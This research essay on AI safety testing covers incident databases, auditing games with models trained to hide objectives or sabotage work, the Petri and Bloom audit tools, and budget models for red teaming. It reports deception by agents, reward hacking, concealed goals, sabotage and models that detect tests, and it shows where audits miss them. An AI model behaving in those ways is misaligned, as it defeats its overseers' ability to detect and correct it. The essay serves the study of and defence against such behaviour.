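Press coverage also determines much of what gets counted. The public might not have learned of the German wiki without Reuters. According to CTech, Reuters could not determine how many other incidents OpenAI's investigators had found. Reporters are drawn to a death or a famous victim, but probably not to slightly worse medical advice given to thousands of people.

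Specialist collections avoid some of these problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. METR found more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests and included the 18 cases it considered most interesting. Of the 24 cases from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI post, so the company that published the most detail looks the worst. METR cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe incidents.

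### Safeguards, luck or a danger not yet present

A developer could object that incident records understate the value of testing for listed threats. On this view, nobody has recorded a mass-casualty attack with a weapon built with AI's help because developers test for that danger and block it. Incident databases record when safeguards fail but not when they work, so the neglected dangers will always seem to cause most of the harm.

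Like banks' low losses from cyberattacks, a clean record neither justifies cutting the defences nor proves that they work. There may have been no attack because of luck, because models could not yet help enough, or because few people wanted to try.

Anthropic first applied its stronger protections against such weapons in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model would give significant help. The safeguards could therefore have stopped attacks for about 18 months. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in that time is e^(−1.5r). The table assumes that safeguards stop 90% of attacks.

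| Attacks a year without safeguards | Chance of none in 18 months, without safeguards | Chance of none, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 98.5% |

If one attack a year would occur without safeguards, a clean record is about four times as likely with working safeguards as without them, which is moderate evidence that they work. If one attack a decade would occur, a clean record is only 1.1 times as likely with working safeguards. If the danger is not yet present, a clean record is certain with or without safeguards.

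The most direct way to separate these explanations is to compare the same model with its safeguards on and off. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during a cybersecurity test could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents also happened with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. This is good evidence that safeguards prevent some harm from AI agents, but weaker evidence about everyday use, because the tests had instructed the models to attack something.

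Researchers can measure how often safeguards block dangerous answers about biological weapons, but they cannot measure how many of the people asking would have carried out an attack. That number cannot be inferred from the number of refused requests, since many come from curious users and safety testers. Developers would need to find out, probably with help from the police, how many blocked users had materials, skills and a plan.

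Models with freely downloadable weights offer another comparison, because users can remove their safeguards. If such a model could give the same help and no attacks followed for several years, a shortage of capable attackers would seem to matter more than the safeguards on other companies' models. If attempted attacks rose soon after its release, safeguards would seem more important, but people might already have been hurt.

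Near misses would provide evidence sooner than disasters. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and health care record near misses as well as accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that after the attack, METR called on AI companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A useful record would include how many runs or conversations the company had monitored, which safeguards were on, what stopped the model or user, and whether the danger was on the company's threat list at the time.

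## Controlled experiments: what open-ended testing finds

Incident records show which failures got through, but nobody knows how many more an ordinary model contains, so the records can't show what share of failures a search would catch. Researchers get around this by training a flaw into a model and asking other people or AI models to look for it. They can then compare what the search finds with the flaw they planted.

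### Auditing games

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues, a group led by Anthropic researchers, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Its objective was to write whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when the high score came from a flaw in the scoring. They also trained the model not to admit this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

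The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The teams' methods included searching the training data, examining the model's internal workings, and getting the model to write the user's half of a conversation, which can reveal information it has learned not to disclose when writing as the assistant. With only four teams, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, because they know the answer afterwards.

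AI agents can repeat the game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that audited the same model in July 2025. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and runs often failed because the agent stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

That gain is smaller than it sounds. If each run independently succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of four runs will succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. If Anthropic pooled more than a handful of runs, either the runs kept repeating the same mistakes or the pooling lost some correct answers. In either case, extra search effort brings quickly diminishing returns. The 42% may also be too high, because Anthropic used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

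Anthropic built another agent for broad red teaming, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel without looking for any particular failure. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. This is one of the few published detection rates for strictly open-ended testing, but with only ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A person also had to read the many possibly worrying transcripts that the agent produced.

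### How an automated audit works

Anthropic turned this approach into an open-source tool called Petri, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An audit goes as follows:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to create. In one example, the model under test receives private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation, playing both the user and any tools.
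3. A classifier checks the auditor's messages as it goes and asks for a rewrite if one looks unrealistic.
4. A judge model reads the finished transcript and scores it on a preset list of qualities, such as deception or cooperation with misuse.
5. A person reads the transcripts with the highest scores and decides which of them show a real problem.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) comes with 181 seeds. For each tested model, Anthropic ran every seed with two auditor models, which produced 362 transcripts, and had three judges score each transcript, which produced 1,086 sets of scores. For Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, Anthropic separated the auditor from the tested model so that users can modify each separately. It also handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer would control the tool.

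A companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), tests for behaviours that a researcher has already described. One model interprets the description and writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Another acts them out with the tested model, and a judge scores the results. Bloom distinguished models with a planted quirk from those without it in nine of ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model did about as often as the modified one.

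Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. They needed only a few days to design and run tests for four behaviours on 16 models. If researchers can build a test that quickly once somebody has named the problem, open-ended testing is worth more, because each discovery can soon become a test for every later model. The current version of Bloom, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates Petri seeds and judging criteria from a description of a behaviour.

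### Detection rates on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues made the largest set of models with known flaws. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering every user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways, for a total of 56.

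An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The last column below is a rough measure of false alarms, assuming that each successful run contains exactly one correct guess and that somebody checks all ten guesses from every run.

| Tools the investigator had | Runs that found the behaviour | Guesses to check per discovery |
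|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | 28 |
| Chat, plus the results of a Petri audit with standard seeds | 30.9% | 32 |
| Chat, plus a version of the model altered to be more honest | 22.3% | 45 |
| Chat, plus varied openings that the model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% | 19 |
| Chat, plus varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% | 19 |
| Chat, plus varied passages for the model to continue outside any conversation | 58.0% | 17 |

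The three best tools all have a helper model write a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Variety in the prompts therefore seems to have mattered more than the technique.

Extra information sometimes misled the investigator. The "honest" version of the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator then looked for them. The investigator could also misinterpret good evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described one model growing far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator took this for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

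Detection depended heavily on how the flawed model was trained. The average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It was 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. On that hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better overall.

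The investigator reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make users emotionally attached without special tools, because these behaviours showed up in ordinary replies. The flattery and the attempts at attachment resemble sycophancy and emotional reliance, two problems that OpenAI's release tests missed in 2025. A simple open-ended search might therefore have caught both, although the investigator knew that each model was hiding something, which made the search easier. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI also overrode its testers' doubts, so a better search would have helped only if the company had acted on the result.

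### False alarms and human review

All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the experiment can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two sound versions that had no such training. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

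He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the other two. Coin tosses would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The two models that weren't saboteurs still raised some suspicion, and one had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, so a real audit would have spent more time on them.

The automated part of the audit flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The judge usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, hid those scores. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading high-scoring transcripts. A developer that looked only at average scores would have passed two models that had stated their intention to sabotage it.

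This was easier than a fully open search because Bowman knew the danger was sabotage and because the models had not been trained to hide it.

Human reading time is probably the scarcest resource in this kind of testing. If each transcript takes five minutes to read, one person would need 175 hours to read all 2,100. In two hours Bowman could have read about 24, or roughly 1%, so the search relies on the judge to rank the transcripts most worth reading at the top. The published figures are mostly counts of transcripts and tokens, so it is hard to estimate from them what a discovery costs in salaries or computing.

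### Methods that need less direction

Petri still needs somebody to think of a situation. Comparing a new model with an older one avoids this, since the older model provides the standard and any difference is worth investigating. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 messages from real chatbot users. A language model described how each pair of replies differed, and software grouped similar differences. A language model then summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "this model gives more harmful advice", and the researchers checked these hypotheses on 500 new messages.

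Researchers tested the method on two models with known flaws. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 17 of the new messages (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. The method missed the other model's flaw, a tendency to assume that the user is a woman, because the messages rarely prompted it. The method also found an undocumented change between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%. That difference is harmless, and a reviewer would have to sort through many like it to find one that matters.

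Researchers can also compare the models' internal activity. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program to break down the activity of two models into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Some features are in both models and others are in only one. Although the program wasn't directed to look for politics, they found a feature tied to the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen, a Chinese model, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. They could turn censorship up or down by changing the Qwen feature.

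To measure what this method misses, Jiralerspong and Bricken built an artificial case with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Their version found more of the 102 than earlier versions did, but it usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a danger is worse than checking a harmless lead. The trade is good as long as reviewers have time to check the leads, but on real models the method produces thousands of features.

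In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The method was applied to GPT-5.1 only after the model's release, but it found a new form of reward hacking, "calculator hacking", that it could have caught before release.

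Users have already supplied the situations this method tests, so no one has to imagine them. But users of the old model will not have asked for things that only the new one can do. The main study also left out business customers and OpenAI's coding agent, so it would have been unlikely to catch agents breaking into other companies' systems. The method's frequency estimates can also be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2.

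Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, so a search can instead concentrate on the kinds of question that seem to cause them. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for whole categories of ordinary questions that draw bad replies. One of their methods keeps a pool of the questions that have drawn the worst replies so far, has a language model describe what they have in common, and tries new questions that fit all or part of the description. They found that a question about the future of technology was much more likely to get an answer about AI ruling humanity if the user wrote in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

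Few people would have thought to test that combination. But the search checks replies against 12 written principles, such as not being sexist and not encouraging crime. It can therefore find an unforeseen route to a listed harm, but it cannot find a harm missing from the list. It also rewards more severe violations, and variety is only a side benefit of searching for categories instead of single questions.

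### How far the detection rates apply to real flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces inside it, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a flaw that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The gap between their easiest and hardest models shows how much the planting method matters. Marks and colleagues also planted behaviour using documents that described it, the approach that made models easier to audit in the later experiment.

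The bias can also run the other way, because planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about half of the test prompts before they were trained not to confess, and about 2% afterwards. Natural flaws often aren't concealed like this. Automated auditing has found some of them, including Claude Opus 4's tendency to drift into talk of spiritual bliss. These discoveries show that the tools work outside the laboratory, but not how much they miss.

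Petri's seeds and its judge's scoring criteria are a kind of threat list. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a rival auditing method, describes Petri as testing hypotheses specified by researchers. The AuditBench results support this. Petri's standard seeds at the time were mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. Half of the investigators that read Petri's results used their own questions to pursue ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which investigators with ordinary chat almost never raised. Investigators with Petri's results identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for those with ordinary chat, but they identified the model devoted to animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

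Adding seeds helps, and Petri 2.0 has 70 new ones. But Anthropic recommends drawing ideas for seeds from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, which are also where threat lists come from. Scoring transcripts on a vaguer criterion is more promising. Bowman found many of his incriminating examples by reading transcripts that had scored highly for bizarre behaviour, which can be scored without predicting what the behaviour will be.

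The choice of auditor model also limits what the search finds. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 strongly brought out a planted tendency to grow more enthusiastic, while GPT-5 hardly brought it out. According to *ANCHOR*, existing auditors may also refuse to play a malicious user, or play one badly, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. Using auditors from several developers would reduce both problems, as long as they don't all share the same reluctance.

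Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added the realism classifier for this reason. Together, these changes produced a median 47% drop in how often Claude models remarked on being tested. But some models no longer noticed the opportunities for misbehaviour, which now came later and amid dull material, so a lower score could mean either better conduct or a failure to notice the opportunity. Dish, an add-on to Petri described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, puts the tested model inside the actual software people use for coding agents. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations and found that models suspected a test about as rarely as in normal use.

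It is unclear how much auditors gain from access to a model's internals. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the original game. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internal activity raised success from 40% to 47% on the easiest models but lowered it slightly on those with the stronger training against confession. The top three tools did not use the internals, but they did require control over how the conversation is formatted, which an outside tester with an ordinary chat window would not have. Giving outside testers this control and transcripts from real use might help them as much as giving them the weights.

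### The missing comparison at equal cost

A few studies come close, but no published experiment seems to have given open-ended testers and testers working from a list of threats the same budget and models, then counted what each group found. That count would be the most useful evidence for deciding how to allocate evaluation effort.

Williams and colleagues compared their replayed conversations with a fixed set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the fixed prompts did so in seven. But the comparison covered only types of misbehaviour that OpenAI already tracked, and the two methods had unequal budgets.

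Rahn and colleagues gave their guided search and random sampling the same number of questions, and guided search did better in every setting they tried. Only violations of the 12 principles counted, so random sampling got no credit for finding anything else. The same model steered the guided search and scored the results, which also gave guided search an advantage.

In AuditBench, every investigator could write the same amount. Investigators with ordinary chat did slightly better than those with Petri's results, even though the Petri conversations took extra compute. Prepared scenarios, or seeds, can therefore be worse than none if they concern the wrong dangers. Petri's seeds were not written for these 14 behaviours, so this is a fair test of how well seeds find unlisted flaws, but not of how well they find the sabotage they were meant to reveal.

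A proper experiment would hide various flaws in some models and none in others. Both groups of testers would get the same staff hours and computing, and whatever they spent on false leads would count towards those limits. The organisers could start with the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues have released, but they would need new flaws that neither group had read about.

Listed testing would probably come out ahead overall if the organisers drew most of the hidden flaws from the listed testers' list, and open-ended testing would if they drew few. The organisers would therefore need to report separately how many listed and unlisted flaws each group found per hour. A developer could then combine those rates with its own estimate of how much of the danger lies outside its list.

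## Mathematical models: dividing a testing budget between listed and unlisted failures

Software engineers studied a simpler version of this problem decades before anyone tested a language model. They asked whether a tester should sort a program's possible inputs into categories and test each category, or pick inputs at random. Category testing resembles testing for listed failures, because someone has to decide beforehand which differences between inputs matter. Random testing doesn't require that decision, so it can find failures that no category describes.

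### Testing by category or at random

If a share θ of all inputs makes a program fail, the chance that n random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n

With two categories, whose failure rates are θ₁ and θ₂ and which receive n₁ and n₂ tests, the chance is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂

A hypothetical program has 10,000 possible inputs, 100 of which make it fail. A tester has time for 20 tests and suspects one group of 1,000 inputs. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure.

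| Where the 100 failures are | 20 random tests | 10 tests in each category | 2 tests in the suspected category, 18 in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in the suspected category | 18.2% | 61.5% | 18.8% |
| Spread evenly | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| None in the suspected category | 18.2% | 10.6% | 18.2% |

Categories help much more when the tester's suspicion is right than they hurt when it is wrong. If the top and bottom rows are the only possibilities, concentrating on the suspected category is worthwhile whenever the suspicion is more than about 15% likely to be right.

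The last column uses proportional sampling, which gives each category tests in proportion to its size. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports a proof that, under certain conditions, this is the only kind of category testing that beats random testing wherever the failures are. In this example, getting that guarantee means losing almost all the benefit of category testing.

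Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, surprised many engineers with simulations in which category testing was only slightly better than random testing. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 category tests, so random testing could take less work overall if the categories took long to devise. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed mathematically that category testing is never worse than random testing if all categories are the same size and get the same number of tests, but that badly chosen categories can make it many times less effective.

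Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the assumptions behind the simulations and concluded that categories help only by directing more tests to places where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that was written by an inexperienced programmer, has failed before, was changed late, or makes a colleague uneasy. Gutjahr (1999) later found more support for categories, showing that the earlier comparisons had favoured random testing by treating failure rates as known in advance.

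Hamlet and Taylor thought category testing was the only option for catastrophes, since random tests would almost never trigger such rare failures. It takes about 4.6 million random tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. A tester who knows how a disaster could happen can look for it directly. This is a good argument for testing AI systems for listed threats such as biological weapons, but it applies only to disasters that somebody has thought of.

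Passing the category tests is weak evidence that the program is reliable in general. One successful test in each of 100 categories gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

Random testing also differs somewhat from open-ended red teaming, because red teamers choose unusual prompts on purpose instead of drawing them by chance. Both methods require a way to recognise failures. Hamlet and Taylor point out that most software has no automatic check on whether an output is correct, which makes very large random tests impractical. Red teamers may have to recognise harms that nobody has defined.

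### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Testers can estimate how much their search has missed from the failures they have seen only once. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* connects it to their wartime work on the German Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation belongs to a kind not yet seen, is

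missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

If 200 test sessions yield 14 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 7% (14 ÷ 200). This works because any of the 200 sessions could have come last. The failure in that last session would have been new only if no other session contained it, which is true of 14 of the 200.

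The estimate is rough with only 200 sessions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on its error, which at 95% confidence is 36 percentage points in either direction. The actual error is usually much smaller, probably a few points in a case like this, but guaranteeing an error of at most three points would take almost 29,000 sessions.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. He compared fuzzing to an ecologist's search for species in a rainforest. In his example, a "species" is a distinct path through the code of an image-processing library.

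| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen exactly once | Chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

The expected wait for a new path grew from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach, and after 24 hours it had found 98%. Another six days raised the figure only to 99.7%, and the fuzzer never crashed the program. Böhme suggests that a tester could reasonably have stopped after the first day.

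A developer who recalculates the estimate after every session and stops at the first low value will sometimes stop because of luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level, loses money whenever one appears, and wins a little whenever none does. The gambler is unlikely to get rich unless the chance is that low, so the developer can check the winnings at any time and stop once they are large.

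Li and colleagues tried the method on almost 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance of seeing a new kind of failure started at about 15%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that this chance had fallen below 10%. Having a cheap automatic labeller do most of the labelling cut the number of sessions that needed a careful label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

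The count of 538 depends on how finely failures are divided into kinds. If "leaks a password" and "leaks an encryption key" are separate kinds, there will be more kinds, and more of them will appear only once. Deciding whether a bank's loss had a new mechanism involves the same difficulty.

### Severity and the testers' habits

A missing-mass estimate does not measure how severe unseen failures would be. Suppose the 7% figure is right and each new kind of failure costs €1,000. The expected cost is then €70 a session. If one new kind in a thousand instead costs €1 billion, the expected cost rises to about €70,000 a session, but the 200 test sessions would almost certainly look the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected cost of unseen failures if a failure too rare to detect can do unlimited harm.

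The estimate also applies only to the process that produced the observations. Suppose red teamers write 200 prompts in English and keep finding the same five failures. No kind of failure appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That may be about right for their next prompt, but a user who writes in Korean or runs the model for three days could still encounter a new failure. Böhme states the same limit for his fuzzing results, which cover only the inputs his fuzzer could generate.

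The estimate can also be wrong when testers learn from their successes. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and try variations of them, so the chance of triggering a particular error rises as the search continues. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, warn that an engineer who stops when the standard estimate looks low enough is "vastly misled" and may need to search orders of magnitude longer. An AI red teamer that builds on its most successful prompts probably has the same problem.

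Replayed conversations are closer to the random sample that the estimate requires. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats were also informative, so outside testers could replay conversations without a company's private logs.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer may know which behaviour to worry about but have too few tests to see it. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it refuses 9,999 times may still get a harmful answer on the next try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the probability of a bad answer for each test prompt, take the ten highest, and extrapolate to the worst prompt in a much larger set.

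The formula assumes that, for the most dangerous prompts, −log p falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, where p is the probability of a bad answer. In an invented example, p is one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000, so −log p (in base 10) falls by one-third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it reaches about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which is one bad answer in 60. The developer would have predicted this serious weakness before seeing any bad answers.

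Jones and colleagues fitted a curve to the ten worst of 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct probability. A simpler method fitted a curve to all 900 prompts, but its forecasts were less accurate and more often too low.

They also used the forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget. The forecasts predicted whether a tester would find the more dangerous prompt by generating many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. These predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time. The improvement is modest, but this is one of the few tests of a rule for allocating red-teaming effort.

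Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, later reduced the number of samples needed to measure the individual probabilities. Asking a model once can miss rare harmful answers. One small Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. The team altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. If the altered version gives a particular answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. This method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as asking the original model repeatedly.

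Other researchers have worked on related parts of the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too low to estimate by ordinary sampling. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines how to choose which prompts to sample repeatedly when the budget is fixed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the AI agents themselves so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst failures.

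All these forecasts need a named behaviour and a way to recognise it. They improve testing for listed failures whose frequency people have underestimated, but they cannot find a category of failure missing from the list. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts came from the same source as the real ones, and tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewrite of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

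### The equal-return rule

Suppose a developer has a budget of B units of effort, where a unit could be a week of one tester's time and the computing that goes with it. The developer spends x units on listed testing and y on open-ended red teaming. Expected harm starts at L from listed failures and U from unlisted ones, and each further unit removes a constant proportion of what is left:

remaining harm = L × e^(−ax) + U × e^(−by), with x + y = B

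The rates a and b measure how productive each activity is, including how much of what testers find gets fixed. One more unit of listed testing removes about aL × e^(−ax) of harm, and one more unit of open-ended red teaming removes about bU × e^(−by). If the first amount is larger, the developer can reduce the total by moving a unit to listed testing, and if the second is larger, by moving a unit the other way. There is nothing left to gain when the two are equal:

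aL × e^(−ax) = bU × e^(−by)

The last unit spent on each funded activity should therefore remove the same expected harm. An activity should get nothing if even its first unit would remove less than the last unit spent elsewhere.

In an invented case, expected harm is 60 from listed failures and 40 from unlisted ones. The rates are 0.05 and 0.02, and the budget is 100 units. Setting the returns equal gives

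3e^(−0.05x) = 0.8e^(−0.02(100 − x))

x = (ln 3.75 + 2) ÷ 0.07 ≈ 47

The best split is thus about 47 units for the list and 53 for open-ended red teaming, which leaves harm of 19.6. At that split, the last unit spent on each removes about 0.28 of harm. Spending everything on the list would leave harm of 40.4, nearly all of it from unlisted failures.

Unlisted failures cause 40% of the harm in this example but receive 53% of the effort, because listed testing works faster and runs out of useful work sooner. With a budget of 26 units or less, the same rule would put the whole budget into listed testing, because the first unit of listed testing removes nearly four times as much harm as the first unit of open-ended red teaming. A small company and a large one facing identical dangers could therefore correctly choose very different splits because their budgets differ.

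Changing only the productivity of open-ended red teaming gives these results:

| Rate for open-ended red teaming | Listed testing | Open-ended red teaming | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 87 | 13 | 40.3 |
| 0.005 | 58 | 42 | 35.7 |
| 0.02 | 47 | 53 | 19.6 |
| 0.08 | 61 | 39 | 4.6 |

Open-ended red teaming gets little effort when it finds failures very slowly, and its share also falls when it finds them so quickly that it finishes early. At a discovery rate of 0.005, it still gets 42 units of effort, although this removes only 7.5 of the 40 units of unlisted harm. Testing for listed failures has so little left to find by that point that more of it would remove less harm than even a slow open-ended search.

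The best share of effort to spend on unlisted failures depends partly on how much of the harm they cause. If they caused 21% of it, the low end of the bank range for unforeseen mechanisms, the best share of effort at the original rates would be 39%. At 42%, the top of that range, it would be 54%. Calculating the best share also requires knowing the budget and how fast each activity finds or prevents harm, which matters as much as the share of harm.

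### Adding resilience to the budget

Resilience works differently in the model, because it reduces harm from listed and unlisted failures alike. Suppose z units of resilience divide all the remaining harm by 1 + 0.02z:

remaining harm = (60e^(−0.05x) + 40e^(−0.02y)) ÷ (1 + 0.02z), with x + y + z = 100

The best split becomes about 42 for listed testing, 38 for open-ended red teaming and 20 for resilience, leaving 18.6 units. That is only one unit better than the best split without resilience, because the effort spent on resilience comes from two activities that were already working fairly well.

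Resilience helps much more if open-ended red teaming is unproductive. At the lower rate of 0.005, the best split is 39 for the list, nothing for open-ended red teaming and 61 for resilience, which leaves harm of 21.9 instead of 35.7. In this model, resilience and open-ended red teaming are largely substitutes, since both reduce the harm from dangers missing from the list. The figure of 0.02 for resilience is invented, like the others, and it might be much lower for a developer that can't protect outsiders from its model's failures.

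### Heavy tails, overlap and irreversible harm

Heavy tails make the starting figures unreliable. A bank with ten years of records could be wrong by a factor of nine about its worst losses, and an AI developer knows less about unlisted harm than a bank knows about fraud. However, the best split is less sensitive to error than the harm estimate is. If the true unlisted harm were anywhere from 13 to 120 instead of 40, the best share for open-ended red teaming would range from 37% to 68%. Keeping the share at 53% would leave about 15% more harm than the best share would at the low end, and 11% more at the high end.

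The rule fails if the tail is heavy enough. If losses follow a Pareto distribution in which doubling the size of a loss at most halves the chance of exceeding it, the average loss is infinite, so there is no finite expected harm to minimise. In reality harm has some maximum, but the answer then depends mostly on what maximum the analyst assumes. The analyst would do better to minimise the chance of exceeding a chosen level of harm.

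The smooth exponential curve is also less reliable when harm is heavy-tailed. Testers tend to find common failures first, and the worst failures may be rare. If one of ten unlisted failures accounts for 90% of the harm, a search could find the other nine and remove only 10% of it. Returns from repeated effort can also diminish faster than the curve predicts, as they did when Anthropic combined many runs of its auditing agent.

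Overlap between the two activities can move the best split either way. Open-ended red teamers sometimes find a new route to a listed harm. If each unit of their work also reduced the remaining listed harm by 1%, the best share of the budget for red teaming would rise from 53% to 65%. Testers working from a list sometimes notice unlisted failures. If each unit of their work reduced the unlisted harm by 0.5%, the best share for red teaming would fall to about 44%. A newly discovered failure can also become a listed test for every later AI model, but the calculation leaves out this benefit because it covers a single budget.

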